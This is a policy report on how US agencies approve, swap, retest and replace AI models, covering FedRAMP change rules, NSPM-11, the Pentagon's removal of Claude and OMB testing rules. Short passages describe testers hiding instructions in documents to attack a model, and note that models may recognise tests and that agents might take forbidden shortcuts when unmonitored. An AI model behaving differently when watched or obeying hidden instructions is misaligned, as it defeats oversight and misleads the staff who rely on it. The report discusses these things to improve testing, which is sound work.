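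Chatbots can also spread quickly enough to create the same dilemma as GCC High. FedRAMP wrote in November 2026 that agencies were already widely using products with only pilot certifications, though it lacked the data to show how widely. In July, it had stopped publishing the number of agencies reusing each certification. If reviewers find a serious flaw in one of these products, outsiders will not be able to tell how many agencies would lose access if it were removed, and the agencies that rely on it most will have the strongest reason to ask FedRAMP to leave it in place.

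## What happens when an approved model is changed, retired or replaced

A security review covers a service as it was at the time. Suppliers then add models, withdraw old ones and connect new tools, so agencies need a way to tell which changes should prompt a new look at the risks. FedRAMP calls these significant changes, meaning changes "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system".

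### From permission to notice

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a page that the programme now keeps only for reference, describes the older process, in which a supplier needed permission for most significant changes. The supplier first met the agency's authorizing official, the person responsible for the ATO, and presented an analysis of the security impact. Unless they agreed that the change was routine, the supplier wrote a formal request and hired an assessor, who wrote a test plan. The official had to approve the request and the plan before the supplier could make the change. The assessor then tested the result, and the official either accepted it or required the supplier to fix it or return to the previous version. For a small change, the official could accept a letter from the assessor in place of the test plan and report.

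Suppliers needed approval for some changes to an approved AI service, including adding a model. A supplier that wanted to offer every numbered release from a single developer would have gone through the approval process about five times a year.

In April 2025 FedRAMP proposed to end advance approval for most changes, calling the requirement a "devastating bottleneck". One agency's official could hold up an improvement that every other agency wanted. Suppliers had a reason to run separate government editions so that the wait would not affect their commercial customers. FedRAMP also thought the delays made services less secure by discouraging suppliers from improving them. It reasoned that an agency that grants an authorization to operate has already accepted that the supplier will keep improving the service.

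That reasoning works well for ordinary software, where a better encryption module does the same job more safely. It works less well for language models, because a new model does the job differently and the official who granted the ATO may never have seen the new model work.

FedRAMP's current rules, in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sort changes into four types. The table lists the last type under its earlier name, impact categorization. FedRAMP now calls it a certification class change.

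| Type of change | What the supplier must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Nothing (FedRAMP discourages formal notices) | Ordinary software patches |
| Adaptive | Notify within 10 business days after finishing | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
| Transformative | Notify at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 before, then within 5 after finishing and 5 after verification | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal data |
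| Impact categorization | Obtain a new assessment | Moving a service from Class C to Class D |

Suppliers have been able to adopt these rules since July 2026. The grace period for those on the older Rev5 route ends in June 2027, so some services may still follow the old process.

The supplier decides which type of change it is making. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP made suppliers solely responsible for that decision and said they need not consult an assessor about an adaptive change. Under the 2026 rules, suppliers must keep records of how they decided and show them to FedRAMP on request.

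The final rules are also looser than FedRAMP's first proposal. The April 2025 draft barred suppliers from making a transformative change until an outside assessor agreed, and encouraged them to leave agencies out of such changes by default where possible. The 2026 rules only recommend an assessor's review, and only where something needs a human check.

### A new model behind the same screen

Suppose an agency's staff use a certified chatbot to summarise benefit claims, and the supplier replaces the model behind it with a newer one. The interface, sign-in process and data centre stay the same. Under FedRAMP's rules, the supplier goes through a fixed sequence of tests.

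The supplier first decides whether the change is significant. If it concludes that the new model makes no real difference to security or privacy, the notification rules do not apply and the agency may not be told. A careful supplier would treat the change as significant, since the new model may be more or less vulnerable to instructions hidden in a claimant's document.

The swap is an adaptive change. It does not move the service to another class, so it needs no new assessment. Routine changes include normal fixes in a regular development cycle, and a supplier might reasonably count a small correction to an existing model as one, but moving every customer to a new main model takes planning. The swap would be transformative if the new model ran on another company's servers or came with a feature that used the agency's files in a new way, but neither is true here. FedRAMP's own example of an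 added model also points to adaptive, although replacing a model affects staff more than adding one because they lose the old one.

After an adaptive change, the supplier must verify that existing functions still work and that the configuration is secure. Here, it would confirm that staff can still upload a claim and receive a summary. FedRAMP does not require anyone to check whether the summaries are as accurate as before. If the new model left out important medical evidence for one claim in 20, the change would still be adaptive, and the supplier could truthfully report no new security risk.

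The agency also finds out late. The supplier has ten business days to give notice after it finishes the change, so during a gradual rollout some staff could use the new model for much longer than two weeks before the notice arrives. GSA's new AI clause sets a shorter deadline of seven days, but only for changes that make a model materially worse, which someone has to test the model to discover. OMB's separate rules require agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI. For other AI, nobody has to retest the model's behaviour unless the contract requires it.

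FedRAMP had a practical reason to treat new models leniently. Developers release numbered models about every eleven weeks. If each one counted as transformative, agencies would get 30 business days' (six weeks') notice, and staff would wait for a new model for more than half the time before its successor came out. A shorter notice period, such as two weeks, would have delayed staff much less and still let an agency run a quick test first.

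### Pinning, accepting or retesting

An agency can limit changes to an approved model by pinning a version. An application that uses a model through a programming interface names the model in each request. If that name refers to one fixed version, as Anthropic's full model names do, the request goes to that version until the supplier retires it. Pinning keeps the model that officials tested, along with its known faults. It is harder in a finished chat product, where the supplier decides which models appear in the menu. Even in an agency's own application, the supplier can still change the filters and other software around the model.

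An agency can instead accept updates automatically, as anyone who uses ChatGPT at home does. This is the cheapest choice and keeps staff close to the newest models. It suits work where a person reads the output and can easily spot a mistake, such as drafting an email. The danger is greatest in tasks where errors are rare and hard to see, because staff may have stopped checking closely by the time a new model makes different errors.

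Retesting each update before staff receive it combines the benefits of the other two approaches, but it takes people and time that many agencies lack. It also works only if the old version keeps running during testing, so in practice an agency has to pin one version to test the next. The agency doesn't have to test every release. If the pinned model stays available for a year, the agency can skip four releases and test the fifth.

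How long a pinned model stays available depends on the supplier. Anthropic's published policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. As of 2025, Amazon's policy was to give at least six months' notice for the models it hosts. These minimums are about a thirtieth and a tenth of a five-year contract, so an agency should expect to change models before such a contract ends.

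The notice is also short compared with the time agencies take to buy a replacement. The Pentagon takes a median of 29 days to place a small order, so 60 days is usually enough for that, but it takes 255 days to make an award of $50 million or more. ChatGPT Enterprise took almost eight months to get from the priority list to FedRAMP's approval, about four times as long as the notice period. In practice, an agency with 60 days' notice can only move to a model that it has already bought and authorized, usually the same supplier's next one.

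Agencies could ask for longer notice in the contract, or for a guaranteed period in which both versions run. Suppliers have some reason to refuse, because an old model takes up chips that could serve a newer one.

### The modification clause in NSPM-11

FedRAMP lets suppliers make most changes first and tell agencies afterwards. President Trump set nearly the opposite rule for national security systems in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others to ensure that no company can stop them from using an AI system they depend on, degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It also directs them to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay".

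Replacing the model is about as large a modification as a supplier can make. If an official has to approve each replacement after a proper test, staff will have to wait for the new model. If the official approves every replacement on the day it arrives, staff get the newest model right away, but the clause gives them little protection.

The memorandum defines terms such as "reliability" and "steerability" but does not define a material modification. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) leaves out the word "material" and describes a ban on modifying a system without prior approval. Without that word, the clause would cover small bug fixes. Agencies have to follow the memorandum's wording, but contracting officers who worry about getting this wrong may prefer the stricter version.

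The clause also covers what a company is able to do. A supplier that hosts a model in its own data centre can always switch it off, whatever it has promised. To meet the clause literally, the government would need to run the model on hardware that the supplier cannot reach. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reads the clause as a ban on "kill switches", backed by the threat of ending the contract. That threat may deter a company, but carrying it out would take away the model that the military was relying on.

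Even a normal retirement is a problem under this clause, because a supplier that shuts down an old model prevents the government from using it. With sixty days' notice, officials would know about the retirement in advance but have no say in it.

Agencies can get new models quickly without giving up approval if the supplier adds each new model beside the old one and lets the agency decide when to switch. The existing system would stay as it was, so officials would only have to approve the switch, and staff who need the newest model for less sensitive work could have it sooner. The supplier would need extra computing capacity and would have to keep models running past their usual retirement dates, and the government would probably have to pay for both.

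In an emergency, FedRAMP lets suppliers make even transformative changes immediately and send the paperwork later. The public text of NSPM-11 has no such exception. If a developer discovered that attackers could make a model leak files, waiting for approval would leave the military exposed, so contracts should authorize certain kinds of urgent fix in advance.

Civilian and military customers may also make conflicting demands on a shared service. FedRAMP thinks no single agency should be able to block improvements to a service that others use. A military customer with a right of approval could block them unless the supplier built a separate edition for that customer, and separate editions were one of the problems FedRAMP was trying to end.

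### Taking Claude off the classified networks

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best available evidence of how long it takes to replace a model that staff already depend on. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use. Until early 2026, its Claude was the only language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Staff mostly used it like a chatbot, to summarize large amounts of raw information, and it was not connected to weapons.

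Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

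President Trump then ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk, a step that Fortune (2026) called unprecedented. The Pentagon usually reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. On 6 March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.

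The Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk while still using Claude in military operations in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, saying in March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from Anthropic's tools.

The Pentagon signed up other suppliers much faster than it could replace Claude. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and The Decoder later counted eight technology companies with Pentagon agreements. But three months after the removal order, the military was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

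| Date in 2026 | State of the move |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Order to remove Claude within 180 days |
| 17 March | More than a month expected before the transition can start |
| 8 June | Replacement models still in testing |
| 26 August | 90% of products removed |
| 2 September | 180-day deadline |
| 10 September | About 90% moved, the rest due by the end of the month |

The August figure comes from the Russian business outlet BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026). The September figure comes from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), which attributes it to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael said that Maven, the military's targeting programme, and related work by the software company Palantir had moved months earlier.

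The move missed its 180-day deadline, with about a tenth of the work remaining a week later. Outsiders can less easily check whether the Pentagon met its second target, the end of September, because the systems are classified and the only progress figures are officials' own round numbers. Even on that schedule, the replacement would have taken almost seven months from the removal order, long enough for a developer to release two or three numbered models. Michael's account, as Vincent reported it, included no cost. A full figure would have to include the hours staff spent rebuilding their work, new licences and repeated security reviews.

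Most of this time probably went on the work surrounding the models, since a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and every replacement had to pass security reviews before it could connect to a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network takes months.

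Kahn also worried that staff who had worked with Claude for months might keep looking for its usual mistakes while the new model made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk early in the change that staff would trust the machine too much. A security review would not detect this safety risk.

Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok much faster than either. The replacements may well have been better by then. But Michael led the negotiations that ended with Claude's removal, and a comparison with whichever older Claude model was replaced is weak evidence of whether newer versions of Claude would have done better.

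Six months was fast by the Pentagon's standards, and the defence secretary personally backed the schedule. Claude was also doing a relatively simple job, whereas an AI agent that files documents and operates other software would have many more connections for staff to replace.

The courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a 27 August ruling by Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco that the Pentagon was free to drop Claude but could not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies and military contractors to cut ties with it. Her order permanently blocked those measures, which helps explain how GSA could sign a new discount deal with Anthropic in October. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security.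 The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude's continued use in the department's systems posed a national security risk.

Both rulings leave the Pentagon able to choose another supplier, and the dispute is about how far the government can go beyond that. On 20 October, 17 former national security officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, urged the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Vincent's October 2026 report on their brief, they argued that the security label was a pretext and that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

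If the ruling stands, a supplier that wants to keep limits on how the military uses its model risks losing more than the contract. Some companies will drop their limits, and others may avoid military work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer models to switch to.

### Making replacement easier

A modular interface is a layer of software between an agency's applications and the model. The applications send every request in one standard form, and the layer passes it to whichever model the agency has chosen, so programmers don't have to change each application when the model changes. The interface is worth having, and it should also make pinning and side-by-side testing easier. But it does not shorten security reviews or help staff learn a new model's faults. If Palantir's systems already allowed a simple swap, as the Scientific American source suggests, then something other than the interface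 held up the Claude migration.

Instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so an agency that switches models should expect to rewrite some of them and check the results.

Portability clauses give an agency the right to take its material when it leaves a supplier. OMB already requires civilian contracts to protect this right, but its value depends on what the agency can move. Most developers do not hand over the model itself, so the useful items are saved conversations, written instructions, records of past errors and, above all, the agency's own test questions with the answers it considers correct. An agency with a good test set can judge a replacement in days. Agencies need portability even without a commercial supplier: the government itself ran the Air Force's NIPRGPT, yet its users had no export tool.

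The value of a portability clause also depends on when the agency tests it. An agency should try exporting its data in the first months of a contract, while the supplier still hopes to win the option years.

Buying from several vendors is the remedy with the most official support. Michael said that, whatever happened with Anthropic, it had been a mistake to rely on one model because the leading developer can change every month. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying processes so that they could quickly adopt the best models from multiple vendors. If two approved models already run on a network, staff can move urgent work to the second on the day the first becomes unavailable.

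Adding vendors has been slower than the policy suggests. GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok joined it almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A choice of models also does not make up for a limited platform. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, more than the models.

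More suppliers also mean more testing. If three suppliers each release a numbered model every two and a half months, an agency that retests every release will have a new one to test about every 25 days. An agency with few testers might do better with two suppliers, one for daily use and a backup that it keeps authorized and tests often enough to trust in an emergency.

Finally, easier replacement weakens a developer's ability to limit how the government uses its model. When the Pentagon had only one model on its classified networks, Anthropic's refusal caused it months of work. With several suppliers on the same terms, one supplier's refusal would matter much less. People who think elected officials should decide how the military uses AI will see this as the main benefit of having several suppliers. Those who saw a developer's limits as a useful check on the government will want Congress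 to write some of those limits into law, so that changing suppliers would not remove them.

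## Safety testing when models change every few months

An agency that can switch models easily still has to test whether the new one does the job. Methods for this exist, but they take a lot of skilled staff time, and the government has been losing those staff.

### What a government test involves

At the office whose staff use a chatbot to summarise benefit claims, testers first need a question narrow enough to answer, such as how often a summary leaves out medical evidence that could change the decision. They also need a pass mark. OMB tells agencies to compare the expected benefit of high-impact AI with their existing process, so the testers should measure how often clerks miss such evidence when they write the summaries themselves. Without that figure, they cannot tell whether a model that misses it in one claim in 20 is better or worse than the clerks.

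The testers then build test data, here a set of old claims with the correct answers. The supplier must not see this data in advance. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the Pentagon's manual for testing AI requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Building the test data is slow. If two specialists each spend 20 minutes marking up each of 1,000 claims, the job takes about 670 hours, or nearly five weeks for a team of four.

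OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI advises agencies to keep their test data from the vendor. But its 2025 memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, lets an agency without access to the model send its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. An agency that does this should not reuse the data in later tests, because it can no longer be sure that the vendor's next model was not trained on it.

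Measuring the errors takes the model a few hours and the people who mark its answers rather longer. Testers also need more cases than they might expect. If the model fails on 50 claims out of 1,000, its true error rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. Rare errors are harder to rule out, and statisticians have a rule of thumb for a test of n cases that finds none at all:

Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

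If a model makes no serious mistakes in a test of 1,000 claims, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above three in 1,000. In an office that handles 100,000 claims a year, the model could still make up to 300 serious mistakes annually.

Testers also attack the system by hiding instructions in a claimant's letter, trying to make the model reveal another person's records, and looking for wording that gets past its refusals. Finally, they watch real staff use it, because some failures come from how people and the system interact. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that fluent and precise answers encourage automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine.

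Agencies rarely publish how long any of this takes. The table gives rough estimates for the claims tool, with a team of four.

| Stage | First test | Retest of a new version | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task and pass mark | 2–4 weeks | None | Judgement |
| Building test data | 5 weeks | 1 week to refresh it | The arithmetic above |
| Measuring errors | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks | 1,000 summaries at 10 minutes each |
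| Attacking the system | 2–4 weeks | 1–2 weeks | The 30 days that a June 2026 order allows for government cyber tests |
| Trial with users | 13 weeks | 2–4 weeks | Maven's 90-day delivery cycle |

A first test takes about six months if its stages are done one after another, and a leading developer would release two more numbered models in that time. A retest takes five to nine weeks, while releases are roughly eleven weeks apart. An agency can overlap some stages to save time, but testing can also easily take longer. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon gave its priority AI projects from January to July 2026 to hold a first demonstration and missed the deadline.

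### Why results expire

A new version of a model has been trained differently from the old one, so any answer may change, including the ones that were right. Suppose both versions leave evidence out of 5% of claim summaries, but the old one does so mostly when the records are handwritten and the new one mostly when the claimant has two illnesses. Their scores are the same, but clerks who have learned to double-check summaries of handwritten records are now checking the wrong ones.

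Test results can vary widely between models. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions, so nobody could have predicted one model's score from another's. Those models are now several generations old, and successive versions from one developer probably differ less than models from rival developers do.

Even showing that a new version is better takes a large test. Testers need about 6,700 claims for each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 4% error rate from a 5% one. They need fewer if both versions summarise the same claims, which is another reason to keep the old version running during the test.

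OMB's M-25-21 requires agencies to set out how they will reassess a high-impact system after a "significant modification", meaning an update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This is a better criterion than FedRAMP's for deciding when to retest, because it covers the system's effects on people as well as its security. A model swap that FedRAMP treats as an adaptive change, needing notice only afterwards, could be a significant modification under OMB's definition. However, an agency often has to rerun its evaluations to find out whether the old results have become misleading.

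### The rules for high-impact AI

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Most of them assume, at least in part, that the system stays as it was.

| Minimum practice | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|
| Test before deployment, under conditions close to real use | The results describe the old model |
| Complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | The agency must reassess after a significant modification |
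| Monitor performance and harm | Monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system |
| Train the staff who operate it | Staff have learned the old model's mistakes |
| Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | The arrangement survives, but reviewers face unfamiliar errors |
| Offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | Little changes |
| Collect feedback from users and the public | Old complaints may no longer apply |

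OMB spells out only the reassessment and the monitoring for changes. The other effects follow from how models work.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices or safely stop using the AI. The rules exempt the intelligence agencies, AI inside national security systems, and some pilots. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in and out where possible, and staff apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice by finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must tell OMB within 30 days, and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver.

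FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on 28 agencies that reporters asked about the deadline. VA documented the most work. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed no completed independent review. Neither of the State Department's two remaining uses had information about appeals. Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not answer.

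These are the agencies' own accounts, and a completed field does not show how good the test was. VA's April entries also do not show whether anyone has retested since a supplier changed its model.

An agency can also comply by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at one of its laboratories this way, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. Both decisions may be right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But agencies are classifying their own uses. The Small Business Administration was among those that found no high-impact uses. That September its inspector general told it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

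OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is the "principal basis" for screening job applicants. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used only to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)). A recruiter who reads only the applications of the 20 candidates an AI tool ranks highest may call that support, even though the tool's ranking eliminated everyone else.

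Agencies have barely used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document-search tool it did not even class as high-impact. Agencies have little need for waivers, which they would have to justify publicly, because they can reclassify systems instead.

### Who does the testing

Most testing falls to the office that wants the system, with help from a few specialist teams. Those teams are small.

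The armed services and defence agencies carry out the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI, and a division of its AI office, CDAO, supports them with assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 reported AI uses across the department as of February, though officials thought the true number was higher. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts that month, or one person for every 126 reported uses.

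CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A council meant to settle department-wide problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials at four Pentagon organisations said that working together could have helped with difficulties they faced in that period.

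GAO also asked ten of these organisations about one AI system each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, the practice that would catch a changed model. Four said their offices had not identified the system's operational risks. Ten systems are too few to represent the department, and the answers date from the summer of 2025, but the officials were answering for systems their own organisations had put forward or were using. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs.

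The Pentagon has also cut the staff of its independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks for the defence secretary and Congress whether major systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, saying some of its work was redundant. The services still run most tests themselves, so the cut mainly removes people who check their conclusions. The office also wrote the manual that keeps contractors away from the government's test data.

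For civilian agencies, the nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body, set it up to test commercial models, mainly for security, and to develop methods others can use. The center recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

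The centre has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired and fired one within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will soften the centre's findings, while supporters think it could bring attention and money. The lack of published reports matters more to an agency choosing a model than which office the staff report to.

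A House committee voted in June to establish the centre in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks intended for government agencies, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

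NIST staff told GAO for its April report that there are no universal AI tests because AI services are so varied and complex. For example, a seizure detector and a maintenance chatbot have almost nothing in common to test. NIST is therefore building tests field by field. In July 2026 it launched a programme that grades models on data it does not release (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so an office that processes benefit claims will have to write its own test for some time.

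### Thirty days before release

Testing a model before its release does not lengthen the wait for it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers choose to give the government a new model up to 30 days before they give it to other partners. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to write classified tests of models' cyber capability and set the score above which the arrangement applies. The order rules out mandatory licensing. In *Harden It or Ship It?*, the law firm Ward & Berry expects that a developer who declines may still have to explain its decision to contracting officials if something later goes wrong.

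The tests measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. This is a sensible priority, since a dangerous hacking tool threatens everyone as soon as it is released, but the tests are nearly irrelevant to the benefits office. The order does not provide for testing whether a model summarises medical records accurately, treats groups of applicants equally or misleads the staff who rely on it. Because the tests are classified, most civilian buyers probably could not read the results. A developer may also keep adjusting a model until release, so the version the government tests may differ slightly from the one agencies receive.

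Another problem with any short test of a model's conduct is that models sometimes remark, without being asked, that they seem to be taking a test. This does not prove that a model would act differently outside the test, but it leaves testers unsure what caused any good behaviour they see. A few days of artificial scenarios cannot resolve that uncertainty.

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently, which weakens some tests much more than others. It has no obvious reason to summarise a claim less accurately during a test, so accuracy scores should mostly remain reliable. Results are most doubtful for AI agents with access to files and other software, because testers want to know whether an agent will take a forbidden shortcut when it detects no monitoring. For these agents, real work under close supervision provides better evidence but takes longer.

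### Three ways to keep up

GSA has gone furthest with automated testing. Its staff repeatedly run the leading models on USAi through the same performance tests to compare versions over time. Once the tests are built, running them costs little. The benefits office could run its 1,000 claims every night, and a sudden jump in the results would show that the supplier had changed the model, perhaps well before the supplier's notice arrived.

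Automatic marking suits questions with a clear right answer. A program can check whether a summary mentions a heart condition, but it can't as easily check whether the summary makes the condition sound trivial. The questions also become less reliable with reuse, because the supplier could train on them. After months of nightly runs, its servers have received every question many times. OMB's rules forbid suppliers to train on agency data without consent, but an agency has few ways to check. Testers should hold some claims back and replace others regularly.

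Agencies could also share their results, though Courtney, a naval officer, says they do little of this now. If the Air Force certified an AI tool for predicting engine faults and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy would start its evaluation from scratch, with no obligation even to read the Air Force's evidence. Courtney accepts that a sonar classifier and an aircraft tracker need different tests, but he objects that the services also disagree about what counts as proof, including sample sizes and which attacks to try. He proposes a common certification with several tiers of assurance. Congress took something close to a first step in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models.

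Agencies can reuse some test results more readily than others. If one agency finds that a model obeys instructions hidden in documents, every agency using that model should know the same day. An accuracy score on veterans' claims is much less useful to the tax authorities. Sharing also spreads mistakes, because every agency will miss a flaw that the common test misses, and experience with FedRAMP suggests that agencies are quick to assume someone else has looked closely. Agencies therefore have strong reason to share attack results but weak grounds for accepting another agency's approval of a whole system.

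The remaining proposal is to give a new model to a few users and widen access as evidence builds up. Maven's small trial contracts followed a similar logic. Suppose the benefits office gives a new version to 20 clerks who each produce ten summaries a day. If the clerks check every summary against the full claim for three weeks, they will have reviewed 3,000. If they find no serious omissions, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 summaries will contain one. Because the model is doing real work, there is also no artificial test for it to recognise.

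At ten minutes a summary, the checking would take an hour and 40 minutes of each clerk's day, and many agencies do not have that time. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An office that skips the checking gathers almost no evidence from its limited rollout.

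The three proposals work best together. An agency can use automated tests to decide within days whether a new version deserves a trial, use other agencies' attack results to shorten the security work, and run a supervised trial to decide whether everyone gets the new version. The trial is the only expensive step, but it also gives the agency the best evidence of how the version performs in its own work.

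OMB's exemption for pilots creates an awkward incentive, because an agency could claim that each new model release starts a new short pilot and never have to follow the full rules for high-impact AI. OMB could prevent this by counting a pilot's length from the day the tool first affected the public, even if the model has changed since.

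## The Pentagon's rule to field new models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to arrange for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. OMB's rules for civilian agencies set no such deadline. An office that carefully retests a new model version needs roughly five to nine weeks, which is longer than the order allows.

### What Hegseth ordered

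The rule takes up one paragraph of the Department of War's six-page AI strategy. Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that are "months or years old". He directed CDAO, its AI office, to agree with suppliers on a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. Suppliers therefore compete partly on how quickly they can deliver new models. The strategy gives the same status to only one other criterion, "model objectivity" (roughly, the absence of ideological tuning), and not to reliability on military tasks.

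The rule requires CDAO to make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days, but not to deploy every model by then. Hegseth did not define deployment, so a preview for a few offices might count.

Elsewhere in the strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a model reliably does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the term, and he may also have meant agreement among officials. Either way, he decided in advance that moving too slowly was the greater risk for every project, from a chatbot that fills in travel forms to software agents that help plan strikes.

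CDAO must report each month on how fast the priority projects deploy, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Neither the reporting requirement nor the funding criteria explicitly include error rates, although "mission impact" could be read broadly enough to cover them.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" in data sharing, authorizations to operate (ATOs), test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. In a speech that month, he said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks and was "blowing up these barriers," according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

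A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. It can waive requirements that do not come from statute and refer other obstacles to the deputy secretary.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to protect their systems in proportion to the risk and to test their security at least once a year, and the board cannot waive that duty. But most of the ATO's procedure, including the documents and the order of sign-offs, comes from policy, so the board could shorten the paperwork or let one service accept another's review.

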